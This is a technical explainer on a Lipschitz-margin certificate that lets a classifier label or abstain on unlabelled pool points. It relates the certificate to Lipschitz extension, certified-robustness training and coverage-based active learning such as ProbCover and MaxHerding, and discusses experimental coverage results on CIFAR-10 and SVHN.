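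With a shared L, the certificate also covers every point whose label is forced. Suppose the score of each class c at z is mᵢ − L · d(z, i) inside the ball of a labelled point i of that class, the highest such value where several of the class's balls overlap, and zero elsewhere. A head with these scores meets the margin condition at every labelled point, and since balls of different classes never overlap, no margin changes faster than L. All classes tie at zero outside the balls, and Khosravani counts a tie as a lack of agreement, so no label is forced there.

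Increasing τ shrinks the balls. With κ = 0, the two rules together output a label exactly when the highest lower envelope at a point is above τ/2, which gives balls of radius (mᵢ − τ/2)/L. At τ = 0.3, the radius of the cat's ball shrinks from 0.4 to 0.325, and the ball still contains the point at 0.3. At τ = 0.5, the radius is 0.275 and the point falls outside. Raising τ works like raising a threshold on a confidence score, where the score is the smallest margin that the labels and assumptions allow.

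This score doesn't have the weakness of softmax confidence described earlier. Multiplying all of a head's scores by ten raises the softmax confidence for a two-class margin of 0.8 from 69% to 99.97%, but it doesn't change the certificate, because m and L both become ten times larger and the radius m/L stays at 0.4. The guaranteed margin also falls as an embedding moves away from the labelled points. Scan B resembles none of the 50 labelled scans, so it probably lies outside every ball, in which case the classifier abstains however confident the trained head is.

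### When the classes have different constants

If each class has its own constant, the paper's two rules can fail to output a label that every head predicts. Suppose L is 2 for "cat" but 4 for every other class. At the point 0.3 from the cat, the margin of "cat" is still at least 0.2, so every head predicts "cat". The upper bound for the other classes is −0.8 + 4 · 0.3 = 0.4. The singleton rule abstains because the other classes stay feasible, and the gap rule abstains because 0.2 is less than 0.4. If L is 3 for the other classes, their upper bound is 0.1, so the gap rule outputs "cat" but the singleton rule still abstains.

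Checking whether the lower envelope is positive works in all three cases. For linear heads with the constants given above and τ = 0, this check finds every label that the two rules find, and sometimes more. This is because the constant for "cat" is the distance between its weights and those of some other class, whose constant must be at least as large. A labelled cat therefore guarantees a positive margin for "cat" at least as far away as it eliminates that other class. The certified region is a union of balls around labelled points, each with radius mᵢ divided by the constant of that point's own class.

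### Nearest neighbours with a cut-off

If all balls have the same radius r, the certificate amounts to nearest-neighbour classification, a very old method, with a distance cutoff. It gives an input the label of the closest labelled point if that point is less than r away, and abstains otherwise. This is because an input inside any ball is less than r from the ball's centre, which is a labelled point, so it is also less than r from its nearest labelled point. The input therefore lies in the balls around both points, and since balls with different labels don't overlap, the two points have the same label.

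With unequal radii, the nearest labelled point may not decide the label. Suppose L is 2, a cat has m = 0.8, and a dog 0.5 away has m = 0.1. Their balls have radii of 0.4 and 0.05. A point 0.3 from the cat and 0.2 from the dog is closer to the dog but lies only in the cat's ball, so it gets the label "cat". This could happen if the trained head's boundary runs close to the labelled dog.

The certificate uses the linearity of the trained head only to calculate L. Suppose two labelled cats are 2 apart, each with m = 0.8, and L is 2. The midpoint is 1 from either cat, outside the balls of radius m/L = 0.4, so the certificate abstains there. Yet every linear head in the version space predicts "cat" at the midpoint. For a linear head, the lead of "cat" over any rival changes at a constant rate along a straight line, so if it is at least 0.8 at both ends, it is at least 0.8 in between. The certificate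 abstains because the version space also contains curved heads, whose scores can dip between the two cats.

### Adding forced labels as if they were real

Semi-supervised learning often uses pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions treated as true labels. The certificate's labels might seem well suited to this, because every head in the version space agrees on them. One could add the certified points to the labelled set, recompute the envelopes, certify the next ring of points, and continue outwards.

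Khosravani's closure theorem shows that adding a point u with its forced label c and a margin bound m_u doesn't change the version space. The bound m_u is zero if the singleton rule gave the label and κ if the gap rule did. Adding this condition can only remove heads, and it removes none because every head in the version space already meets it. Each of these heads predicts c at u, so its margin for c there is at least zero. If the gap rule gave the label, LB_c(u) is at least κ, so each head's margin for c is also at least κ.

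Since the version space is the same, the heads agree on the same points as before, and no new label is forced. For example, at the point 0.3 from the cat, the largest margin that the labels guarantee is 0.2. Even with this value as m_u, the new ball has a radius of only 0.1, so it reaches at most 0.4 from the cat, which is as far as the cat's own ball reaches. The new ball always lies inside the old one, by the triangle inequality.

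Khosravani suggests that closure can help expand a set of labels step by step. The theorem makes it safe to add forced labels, but adding them doesn't force any new ones. The same holds for any version space.

The result changes if one retrains the head on the pseudo-labels and then uses its new margins. Suppose the retrained head has a margin of 0.7 at the point 0.3 from the cat, while L and the other margins stay the same. The pseudo-labelled point then has a ball of radius 0.35, which contains the point 0.45 from the cat. That point now gets the label "cat", although no one has labelled another point. The new certificate is valid for a different version space, whose heads must have a margin of at least 0.7 at the pseudo-labelled point. Neither the labels nor the original assumptions imply this condition.

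Unlike a pseudo-label, a bought label can contradict the forced one. If the hospital pays to label a point inside a benign ball and the label is malignant, no head can fit that label and still meet the old conditions. The trained head must then change to have a smaller m at the benign point or a larger L.

### Lipschitz extension

The envelopes are a version of a classical construction. Given the values of a function at a few points and a limit L on its slope, one can ask what values it could have elsewhere. E. J. McShane and Hassler Whitney answered this in papers published in 1934. If the values at known points xᵢ are aᵢ, and no two of them require a slope steeper than L, the largest and smallest possible functions are

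largest: min (aᵢ + L · d(x, xᵢ)), over all known points
smallest: max (aᵢ − L · d(x, xᵢ)), over all known points

Both functions have the given values at the known points and never exceed the slope limit. Every other function that does the same lies between them.

In Khosravani's setting, each label bounds the margins at its point on one side only. At a labelled cat, the margin of "cat" is at least mᵢ but could be much larger, so the point gives no upper bound on that margin elsewhere. At a labelled dog, the margin of "cat" is at most −mᵢ but could be much lower, so the point gives no lower bound. The lower envelope therefore uses only labelled points of the class itself, and the upper envelope uses only those of other classes.

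Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, used Lipschitz extension to build a classifier for data that come with distances but no coordinates. One example is text strings compared by edit distance, which is the number of changes needed to turn one string into another. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, they look for the function f with the smallest Lipschitz constant that satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 at every labelled point. Let D be the smallest distance between a positive and a negative example. The function has to change by at least 2 over that distance, so its constant is at least 2/D. One function that achieves this is

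g(x) = (distance to nearest negative − distance to nearest positive) / D

It is positive when the nearest labelled point is positive, so it gives the same labels as the nearest-neighbour classifier. Von Luxburg and Bousquet conclude that nearest-neighbour classification is a large-margin method, like support vector machines.

The smallest Lipschitz constant that fits the labelled points also limits the certificate. If all labelled points have the same margin m, points with different labels are at least 2m/L apart, so the common radius m/L is at most D/2, where D is the smallest distance between such points. In the example, the cat and the dog are 1 apart, so the common radius is at most 0.5. A head with L = 2 and a margin of 1 at both points would reach this limit, and the two balls would touch halfway. With the same two labels and the same L, the point 0.45 from the cat would then get the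 label "cat" instead of an abstention.

Von Luxburg and Bousquet warn that a classifier chosen from all Lipschitz functions may overfit. For inputs in a d-dimensional cube, with d at least 3, their measure of how well such functions can fit random noise shrinks only as n^(−1/d) with n examples. Halving it takes 8 times as many examples in three dimensions and 2⁵¹² times as many in 512. Khosravani's certificate avoids this problem because it involves no statistical claim about the error rate on new inputs. Its coverage of a fixed pool depends on how many of the pool's embeddings fall inside the balls, and a few balls can contain many embeddings if the pool is tightly clustered.

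The 2004 paper left open how to compute such classifiers efficiently for large data sets. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2013) addressed this in *Efficient Classification for Metric Data* by using approximate Lipschitz extension and approximate nearest-neighbour search. The running time and accuracy of their method depend on the data's doubling dimension, which measures how many balls of half the radius are needed to cover a ball. The doubling dimension can be far lower than the number of coordinates if the data lie near a curve or surface.

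### Lipschitz-margin training

The radius m/L comes from research on adversarial perturbations, which are small, deliberate changes to an input that make a network give the wrong label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, showed how to calculate a distance within which no such change exists. If L_F is a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of class scores and M is the margin of the correct class, the prediction stays correct for every change to the input smaller than

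M / (√2 · L_F)

The factor √2 is needed because the margin depends on two scores. If the vector of scores moves by a distance D, one score can fall by D/√2 while another rises by D/√2, which reduces the margin by √2 · D.

For networks whose last layer is linear, Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a condition that treats each rival class separately and can yield a larger radius. Consider the linear head from before, with weights (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, 1) and no added constants. At the embedding (0.8, 0), "cat" leads "dog" by 1.6 and "truck" by 0.8, so the margin is 0.8 and, with L = 2, Khosravani's radius is 0.4. Dividing each lead by the distance between the two classes' weights gives 1.6/2 = 0.8 for "dog" and 0.8/1.41 = 0.57 for "truck", so the prediction can't change within 0.57 of this embedding. Khosravani's radius is smaller because it divides the smallest lead, over "truck", by the steepest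 slope, which belongs to "dog". A certificate that treated each rival separately could use the larger radius, but it would need separate bounds on the lead and slope for each pair of classes.

The training method enlarges these radii by adding √2 · c · L_F to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius one wants to guarantee. The network then achieves a low loss only if the correct class leads by more than this amount. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which no perturbation can affect but is useless as a classifier.

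The method estimates L_F by multiplying bounds for the individual layers, and the product can be much larger than L_F. For a network trained in the usual way, Tsuzuku and colleagues calculated a constant about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, so the guaranteed radius was far smaller than it might have been.

Later researchers built networks whose Lipschitz constant is known in advance. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three approaches. The first adds a training penalty that pushes each layer's constant towards 1. The second computes each layer's weights by a formula that always gives a constant of at most 1. The third changes the training steps so that the weight matrices always preserve lengths. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The margin formula has hardly changed. *Lipschitz Thinking* and the review *Lipschitz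 Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) both give it for other ways of measuring distance.

The usual measure of progress is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and whose label provably can't change within a given radius. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report these figures for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14:

| Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
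|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021) | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| LipNeXt, larger and trained with additional generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in a thousand classes, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters reached 57.0% accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at the same radius. At a radius of 1, a separately trained version reached 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 14.2% for the earlier LiResNet network. Methods for certifying whole networks have improved considerably, but they still reduce accuracy a lot on difficult tasks.

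Khosravani uses the same inequality for a different purpose. Tsuzuku and colleagues ask whether a small change to an input could change the label that one network gives it. Khosravani centres each ball on a labelled point and asks whether many different heads agree on the unlabelled points inside it. Neither guarantee shows that the label is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that if a network is confidently wrong about an input, the certificate only guarantees that it remains wrong nearby. Similarly, all the heads in Khosravani's version space may agree on "cat" for a dog whose embedding lies inside the ball around a labelled cat.

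Applying Lipschitz-margin training to the head could also enlarge Khosravani's balls. Scaling down the head's weights doesn't help, because m and L shrink together, but training for a higher ratio of m to L does. The same 50 labels would then certify more points, up to the limits set by the distances between differently labelled points. The additional coverage would come from a stronger condition on the heads, not from more information in the labels.

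Certifying against changes in the pixels requires a Lipschitz bound for every layer of the network. This is a problem for transformers, the design behind most large language models, because their standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Khosravani's certificate needs a Lipschitz constant only for the head, so the embeddings can come from any network, including a transformer. However, there is then no limit on how far a slight change to the image can move its embedding, so changing a few pixels could move a scan from one ball into another with a different label.

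## Choosing a batch of points to label by the area they cover

Suppose the hospital must send all 50 scans to its expert at once, before it knows any labels. It wants to choose scans that will let the certificate label as much of the archive as possible. Khosravani defines the task as choosing k pool points that maximise certified coverage, the share of the pool whose labels are forced.

Certified coverage can't be computed until the points are labelled. With one constant L for all classes, the certified region is the union of balls of radius mᵢ/L around the labelled points, and both mᵢ and L come from a head trained on those labels. The labels also limit the radii directly, because the radii of two balls with different labels sum to at most the distance between their centres.

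Khosravani also considers minimising the average number of classes that remain feasible at a pool point. This average depends on the same unknown quantities. With a shared L and τ = 0, the two objectives are the same, because every point then has either one feasible class or all of them.

### A count that needs no labels

Khosravani's substitute uses only the embeddings, which the hospital can compute in advance. It fixes a radius ρ and says that a chosen point covers every pool point less than ρ away, including itself. The quantity to maximise is

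F(S) = number of pool points less than ρ from some point in S

For example, suppose the pool has six points at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line, the radius is 1.5 and the budget is two labels. The table shows how many points each candidate covers, and how many more it would add if the point at 2 were picked first.

| Candidate | Points it covers | Points it adds after a pick at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
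| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | already chosen |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 |

No candidate adds more points after the pick at 2 than before it, and most add fewer. A set function with this property is submodular. Formally, if A is a subset of B and x is not in B, then

F(A ∪ {x}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {x}) − F(B)

The count F always satisfies this. Adding x increases F by the number of points in x's ball that the earlier picks don't cover. Since B covers everything that A covers, x can't add more to B than to A. F is also monotone, meaning that adding a point never lowers it.

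### The greedy algorithm

There are about 3 · 10¹³⁵ ways to choose 50 scans from 10,000, so the hospital can't compare them all. The greedy algorithm instead picks one point at a time, always the one that covers the most points not yet covered, until the budget runs out.

On the six points, the candidates 1, 2, 3 and 4 tie for the first pick. If the algorithm picks 2, the second pick can add only two more points, for a total of five. If it picks 1, it then picks 4 and covers all six. The first step doesn't account for how many new points each choice leaves for the second pick to cover.

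George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that the greedy algorithm reaches at least a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimum for any monotone submodular function that is zero for the empty set. To prove this for the ball count, let OPT be the largest number of points that any k picks can cover, and let Gₜ be the number that the greedy algorithm covers after t picks.

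1. The k points of the best set cover OPT points between them. At least OPT − Gₜ of these are points that the greedy picks don't yet cover.
2. At least one of those k points must therefore add (OPT − Gₜ)/k or more. The next greedy pick adds at least as many, because it is the best available.
3. So each pick shrinks the shortfall OPT − Gₜ to at most a fraction 1 − 1/k of its previous size. The shortfall starts at OPT, and after k picks it is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT, which is less than OPT/e.

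The guarantee is slightly better for small budgets. It is 63.6% for k = 50 and 75% for k = 2. Since 75% of six is 4.5, the greedy algorithm always covers at least five of the six points in the example, however it breaks ties.

For a particular pool, one can often prove a stronger guarantee. Suppose the 50 greedy picks cover 7,000 scans and no other scan would add more than 10 to that total. Any other 50 scans would add at most 500, so no 50 scans can cover more than 7,500, and the greedy choice is within 7% of the optimum.

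### What the count says about the certificate

Suppose every labelled point has a margin mᵢ of at least γ > 0, and let L be the largest of the class constants. Then the certified ball around each labelled point has a radius of at least γ/L, so every pool point within γ/L of a labelled point has a forced label. F(S) at ρ = γ/L is therefore a lower bound on the number of certified points. Certified coverage can be higher, because labelled points with margins above γ have larger balls.

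Khosravani claims only that these points have "positive evidence" for a label. But a margin is a label's lead over every other label, so a positive margin under every head determines the label.

The 63% guarantee still doesn't apply to certified coverage. The hospital has to choose ρ before it trains a head, but it learns γ and L only after training. If it chooses too large a ρ, some of the scans it counted as covered will lie outside the certified balls. γ and L also depend on which scans it labels. A different set of 50 scans might cover fewer points at radius ρ but produce a head with wider margins, and so certify more points.

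The six points show how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose the greedy picks are 2 and 4, and their labels differ. The two radii then add up to at most 2, so the certificate labels at most four of the six points, including the two bought ones. If the radii are equal, it labels only the bought points, although the two picks cover five points at radius 1.5. Picks at 1 and 4 are 3 apart, so both balls can have a radius of 1.5 and certify all six.

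### ProbCover

The same objective and algorithm appeared four years earlier in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens* (Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues, 2022), for classifiers that answer every input. They called the method ProbCover and wanted it to choose good points to label when the budget is only about one label per class. With so few labels, a trained model is too poor for its uncertainty to be a useful guide.

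They justify the ball count with a bound for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest labelled point. A ball of radius δ is pure if all the inputs in it have the same label as its centre. The purity of δ is the share of inputs whose balls are pure. If coverage here means the share of inputs within δ of a labelled point, then

error rate ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

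To see why, suppose the classifier mislabels an input x that is within δ of a labelled point. The labelled point closest to x is then also within δ and has a different label from x, so the ball around x is not pure. Mislabelled covered inputs therefore make up at most 1 − purity of all inputs. The first term is the error from uncovered inputs if all of them are mislabelled.

A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. Suppose the points at 0, 1 and 2 are negative, those at 3, 4 and 5 are positive, and the hospital labels 1 and 4:

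| Radius | Coverage | Purity | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 67% | 33% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 33% | 67% |

The actual error rate stays at zero in every row because the labelled points and the nearest-neighbour rule don't change with the radius. The bound overestimates the error even at the best radius, since it counts the impure balls around 2 and 3 although neither point is mislabelled.

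A classifier that abstains outside the balls avoids the first term of the error bound. With 70% coverage and 95% purity, the bound is 35% for a classifier that always answers. One that answers only inside the balls is wrong on at most 5% of all inputs, so its selective risk is at most 5/70, or about 7.1%.

Computing purity requires labels that the hospital doesn't have, so Yehuda and colleagues estimate it using k-means, a clustering algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. They use as many groups as there are classes, treat the groups as labels, and take the largest radius at which at least 95% of the balls are pure. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the groups match the real classes.

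Yehuda and colleagues also prove that finding the best set of balls is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They show that balls of equal radius can represent any collection of overlapping sets if the space has enough dimensions, and choosing the best k sets from such a collection is a classic hard problem. They also tried a greedy algorithm that picks the best two balls at a time, but it brought no improvement in practice.

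The ordinary version is fast. For the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, it took about ten minutes to compute the distances on one GPU and about 15 minutes to choose 1,000 images on a CPU.

The embeddings came from self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled images, for example by matching two altered copies of the same photograph. ProbCover did better than the established methods at the smallest budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. Most of the established methods did no better than random choice, or worse. When Yehuda and colleagues measured distances between raw pixels instead of embeddings, ProbCover's accuracy dropped substantially.

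The best radius shrank as the budget grew. This is expected because once the balls cover the whole pool, further picks add no coverage and the algorithm has no basis for choosing. If 20 large balls already cover the hospital's archive, coverage can't help choose the other 30 points to label.

### Covering every point, outliers included

An older method keeps coverage at 100% and minimises the radius instead. Ozan Sener and Silvio Savarese proposed it for neural networks in 2018 as "core-set". It chooses k points to minimise the largest distance from any pool point to its nearest chosen point, which is known as the k-center problem. The usual algorithm repeatedly picks the point whose nearest earlier pick is farthest away. For ordinary distances, the resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible.

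A few unusual inputs can use up most of a small labeling budget. Add a seventh point at 30 to the six on the line. With two labels, the best k-center choice includes the point at 30, since otherwise the radius is at least 25. The other label goes to 2 or 3, and the two labeled points cover four of the seven points at radius 1.5. ProbCover leaves out the point at 30 and can cover the other six with its two labels.

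Yehuda and colleagues show the same effect with 600 artificial points. When each method picked five points, k-center chose only outliers, while ProbCover chose points from dense regions. The researchers also compared the methods on CIFAR-10, where ProbCover did better with 100 labels. When they added 1,000 labels to an initial 1,000, only ProbCover clearly improved on random choice. When they added 5,000 to an initial 5,000, k-center improved on random choice and did better than ProbCover. Khosravani's certificate covered less of the pool with k-center picks than with greedy picks at every budget tested.

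Sener and Savarese supported their method with a theorem. If the trained model has no loss on the labelled points and some smoothness conditions hold, its average loss on the pool is at most proportional to the radius, apart from a small statistical term. *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) works out when this bound is informative, meaning below the largest possible loss. With C classes and deterministic labels, this requires the radius to be less than Δ/C, where Δ is the smallest distance between two pool points with different labels. Equilbey removes the factor C, but the radius must still be below Δ. Every pool point then has the same label as its nearest labelled neighbour, so nearest-neighbour classification already labels the whole pool correctly.

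Reaching such a radius takes far more labels than is practical. On 1,297 small images of handwritten digits, k-center had to label 53.9% of the pool. On 2,000 images from MNIST, a larger collection of digits, it had to label between 87.7% and 93.3%, depending on which of eight distances Equilbey used. Part of the high number of labels is due to k-center itself, but for MNIST with distances between pixels, any method would have to label at least 18.7% of the pool to reach the radius.

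Equilbey also tested greedy k-medoids, which picks the point that most reduces the mean distance from the pool to the labelled points, so a single outlier has little influence. With up to 148 labels, it gave more accurate classifiers than random choice on both image collections, under every distance tried. On MNIST, the average image was farther from its nearest labelled image with k-center than with random choice. However, the classifiers were small, and the choice of method made little difference on two overlapping Gaussian classes.

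### Softer edges

ProbCover treats a point at 0.99 times the radius as fully covered and one at 1.01 times the radius as not covered. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depended heavily on the radius, and that the best radius varied between datasets. When they chose the radius by clustering, ProbCover was the best method on TinyImageNet but clearly worse than its main competitors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They wrote their own code for the clustering step because the original was not public, and one of ProbCover's inventors confirmed that their code was correct.

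Bae and colleagues replace the ball with a similarity that falls off gradually. For two embeddings at distance d, they mostly use the Gaussian

k(d) = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

With σ = 1, the Gaussian similarity k is 0.88 at a distance of 0.5, 0.61 at 1 and 0.14 at 2. The generalised coverage of a set S is the average, over all pool points, of the similarity to the nearest point in S. If k is instead 1 up to the radius and 0 beyond it, generalised coverage is the same as ProbCover's objective. The Gaussian version is still monotone and submodular, because a new pick adds only the amount by which its similarity to each point exceeds that point's current best. The greedy algorithm, called MaxHerding, therefore keeps its 63% guarantee.

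On the six points with σ = 1, the greedy algorithm picks 2 or 3 first and ends with an average similarity of 0.66, while picking 1 and 4 gives 0.74. Greedy selection can therefore still miss the best set under a smoother measure, but a smoother measure changes which points look valuable. Bae and colleagues illustrate this with two clusters, the larger containing 80% of the points. After a first pick in the middle of the large cluster, ProbCover chooses another point in that cluster, just outside the first ball, while MaxHerding chooses the middle of the small cluster.

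Maximising generalised coverage also maximises the ball count averaged over many possible radii. If the radius exceeds d with probability k(d), the expected number of points that S covers is the sum of every pool point's similarity to its nearest point in S. This sum is the generalised coverage multiplied by the size of the pool. With σ = 1, half of these radii are above 1.18. Averaging over radii suits the hospital, which can't know γ/L in advance, although the real radius also depends on which scans it labels.

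MaxHerding did best overall on the image-classification tests, with σ fixed at 1 throughout. Its closest competitor was TypiClust, which sorts the pool into clusters and picks a point from the densest part of each. Bae and colleagues also tested MaxHerding on object detection, where a network must find and outline objects in photographs. The table shows the average scores out of 100 over five runs.

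| Labelled images | Random | k-center | TypiClust | MaxHerding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 600 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 33.4 | 33.2 | 32.5 | 34.9 |

The advantage over random choice is small here, and at 600 images it is no larger than the usual variation between runs. A non-greedy search for the same objective did slightly better than MaxHerding in classification but took more than ten times as long.

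Ball counting handles rare classes poorly. When Bae and colleagues made some classes up to 50 times rarer than others, ProbCover's accuracy sometimes fell as it received more labels, while k-center generally beat random choice. In the hospital's archive, scan B resembles few others, so its ball adds little to the count. ProbCover would probably never choose it, but k-center might choose it early.

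### More rounds, wrong labels and other distances

If the hospital can buy labels in several rounds, it can use what the model learns from the first labels to choose the next ones. In *Uncertainty Herding*, Bae, Oliveira and Sutherland (2024) multiply each pool point's similarity by the current model's uncertainty about that point, and set σ to the smallest distance between two labelled points. With few labels, they adjust the model's confidence so that its uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere, and the method behaves much like MaxHerding. As labels accumulate, σ shrinks and uncertainty matters more. They report better accuracy than MaxHerding at small budgets and than pure uncertainty sampling at large ones.

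Coverage methods usually assume that the expert makes no mistakes. *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025) calls MaxHerding the state of the art for small budgets and combines it with a filter for wrong labels. Wrong labels are especially harmful to the certificate, because a head that fits one can give the same label to every scan in the ball.

The importance of coverage may also depend on how many points have been labeled. In tests on 50 ImageNet classes, *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) found that coverage mattered more at intermediate labeling budgets than at the very start. Self-supervised embeddings raised early accuracy for nearly all methods, so some of the gains that papers attribute to a selection rule may come from the embedding.

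*Fermat ProbCover* (Bhusal, Do and colleagues, 2026) keeps the greedy ball count but changes the distance. The Fermat distance between two points is the smallest total over all routes through other pool points, where a step of length s adds sᵖ to the total. With p = 3, one step of 0.15 adds 0.003375, the same as 27 steps of 0.05. A ball just large enough to cross a gap of 0.15 can therefore extend up to 1.35 along a strand of points spaced 0.05 apart. If each class forms such a strand, the balls follow the shape of the classes and stay purer.

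Starting with no labels, the method was more accurate than ordinary ProbCover on most of eight datasets, which ranged from 1,440 to 70,000 inputs. On photographs of 20 objects, it was less accurate than margin sampling, which labels the inputs whose two highest class scores are closest. But margin sampling started with one label from every class, a considerable advantage when there are 20 classes. Bhusal and colleagues still had to tune the radius for each dataset.

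Khosravani's certificate also does not necessarily cover every point in a Fermat ball, because the constant L limits how fast margins change per unit of ordinary distance. A scan 1.35 away along a dense strand may lie far outside the certified ball even though the Fermat count includes it.

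## What the Lipschitz certificate covers in tests, and when its labels are right

Khosravani tested the certificate on two collections of small photographs, each with ten classes. The pools were 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10 and 26,032 from SVHN, which shows digits from photographs of house numbers. Khosravani computed ResNet-18 embeddings and divided each one by its length. The budgets were 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5% of the pool, or 50, 100, 200 and 500 labels on CIFAR-10 and 131, 261, 521 and 1,302 on SVHN.

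The experiment used three rules in turn to choose the images to label: the greedy ball count, k-center and random choice. For each set of labels, Khosravani trained a head, computed the envelopes, and applied the singleton rule and then the gap rule with κ = 0.

### Certified coverage

The table shows the largest share of the pool that the certificate labelled in each setting.

| Pool | Query rule | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
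|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | greedy | 80.42% | 82.50% | 80.79% | 85.27% |
| CIFAR-10 | random | 51.45% | 69.22% | 74.90% | 85.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | k-center | 13.85% | 21.30% | 29.68% | 42.13% |
| SVHN | greedy | 77.87% | 72.07% | 68.18% | 60.76% |
| SVHN | random | 68.20% | 62.63% | 77.92% | 84.37% |
| SVHN | k-center | 33.56% | 39.72% | 56.76% | 57.95% |

With 50 greedy picks on CIFAR-10, the certificate labels 8,042 images, or about 160 for each label requested. It labels 5,145 with 50 random picks and 1,385 with 50 k-center picks. Linear heads without a slope limit would leave practically the whole pool undecided with only 50 labels, so nearly all of the certificate's coverage depends on the Lipschitz condition.

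k-center keeps its picks as far apart as it can, which leaves plenty of room for large balls around points with different labels. Its low coverage therefore probably has another cause, namely that few images lie near the isolated points it picks.

Greedy choice's advantage over random choice on CIFAR-10 shrinks from 29 percentage points at 50 labels to 13 at 100 and 6 at 200. At 500 labels, random choice covers seven more images. On SVHN, random choice is ahead from 2% onwards, and at 5% it covers 84.4% of the pool, against 60.8% for greedy.

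On SVHN, the greedy method's coverage falls with each increase in the number of labels. The certificate covers about 20,270 images with 131 labels and about 15,820 with 1,302 labels, a drop of roughly 4,450. Coverage falls even though it includes the labeled images themselves, which can contribute up to five percentage points at the largest budget.

Khosravani reports one number per setting, without repeats or error bars. Two random draws of 131 images can give quite different heads, so the dip for random choice on SVHN between 0.5% and 1% may be due to chance. The steady fall in the greedy row is harder to explain by chance.

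### Why more labels can certify fewer images

In an ordinary version space, adding labels never shrinks the agreement region. Here it can, because the existing constraints change. Khosravani points out that training on a different set of labels gives a different head, with different margins and Lipschitz constants.

The earlier example shows how this can reduce coverage. A labelled cat and a labelled dog are 1 apart, with margins of 0.8 and 0.6 and L = 2, so their balls have radii of 0.4 and 0.3. Suppose the next labelled example is a dog 0.1 from the cat. If the head keeps its margin of 0.8 at the cat, the margin of "cat" must fall to zero or below within a distance of 0.1, so L must be at least 8. At L = 8, the first two balls shrink to radii of 0.1 and 0.075. If all classes share one L, the balls around labelled trucks also shrink to a quarter of their radius, even though the new label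 is for a dog.

Greedy selection may run into such pairs more often as the budget grows. Its first picks go to dense regions, which mostly contain one class each. Later picks have to lie outside the existing balls to add anything, and some of those will be in the sparse areas between classes, where the head's margins are small. Random selection keeps putting most of its labels in the dense regions. This explanation would fit the SVHN results, but Khosravani doesn't report the margins or constants that would confirm it.

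The acquisition radius may also have been a poor choice for SVHN. Khosravani's main text doesn't state the radius or how it was chosen. Bae and colleagues found that the accuracy of greedy ball coverage is extremely sensitive to this setting. In their work on Uncertainty Herding, they also note that methods designed for small budgets tend to do poorly at larger ones. Both findings concern the accuracy of classifiers that always answer, so they only suggest what might happen to certified coverage.

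The certificate requires the head to fit every acquired label, which may not be possible at the two largest SVHN budgets. These provide 521 and 1,302 labels, more than the 513 that a linear head can fit in almost any arrangement. The main text doesn't explain what the program does if the head gets a labelled image wrong.

The certificate doesn't have to use all 1,302 labels. If the acquisition radius and tie-breaking rule are the same at every budget, the first 131 greedy picks are the ones that gave 77.9% coverage, and training the head on those alone would restore that figure. But some of the other 1,171 labels might contradict labels that the smaller set certifies. The higher coverage would then include known mistakes, so the drop in coverage from using all the labels could be an improvement.

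### The labels behind the embedding

Khosravani almost certainly used more than the 50 labels. The ResNet-18 was trained on the training images of each collection, and the embeddings came from its second-to-last layer, just before the class scores, which suggests an ordinary classifier trained with labels. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and SVHN has 73,257. If all of them were labeled, the 50 labels in the smallest CIFAR-10 test would be about a thousandth of all the labels that test used.

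Training with labels pushes images of the same class together in that layer, because the final layer has to separate the classes with linear boundaries. A certificate made of balls needs such tight clusters. But a ResNet-18 trained on all of CIFAR-10 typically classifies more than 90% of test images correctly with its original head, without any labels from the pool. Khosravani's experiments don't compare the certificate with that head.

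The hospital in the running example has no such training set. It could use a self-supervised network, as Yehuda and colleagues did for ProbCover, or a network trained on other images. Nobody appears to have measured certified coverage with either.

Features learned from very few labels may not help much. Equilbey compared eight ways of representing 2,000 MNIST digits and measured how often an image's nearest neighbour among 148 random labelled images belonged to a different class. Features learned from 1,000 or more separate labels had fewer such mismatches than all four representations that used no labels, but those learned from 100 labels didn't beat all four.

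### How the certificate compares with confidence thresholds

Khosravani compared the certificate with four other abstention rules, all applied to the same trained head:

- a threshold on the softmax confidence
- a threshold on the difference between the two highest class scores
- conformal prediction, answering only when the label set has exactly one member
- a small gating network modelled on SelectiveNet

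Varying each rule's threshold or equivalent setting gives its risk-coverage curve.

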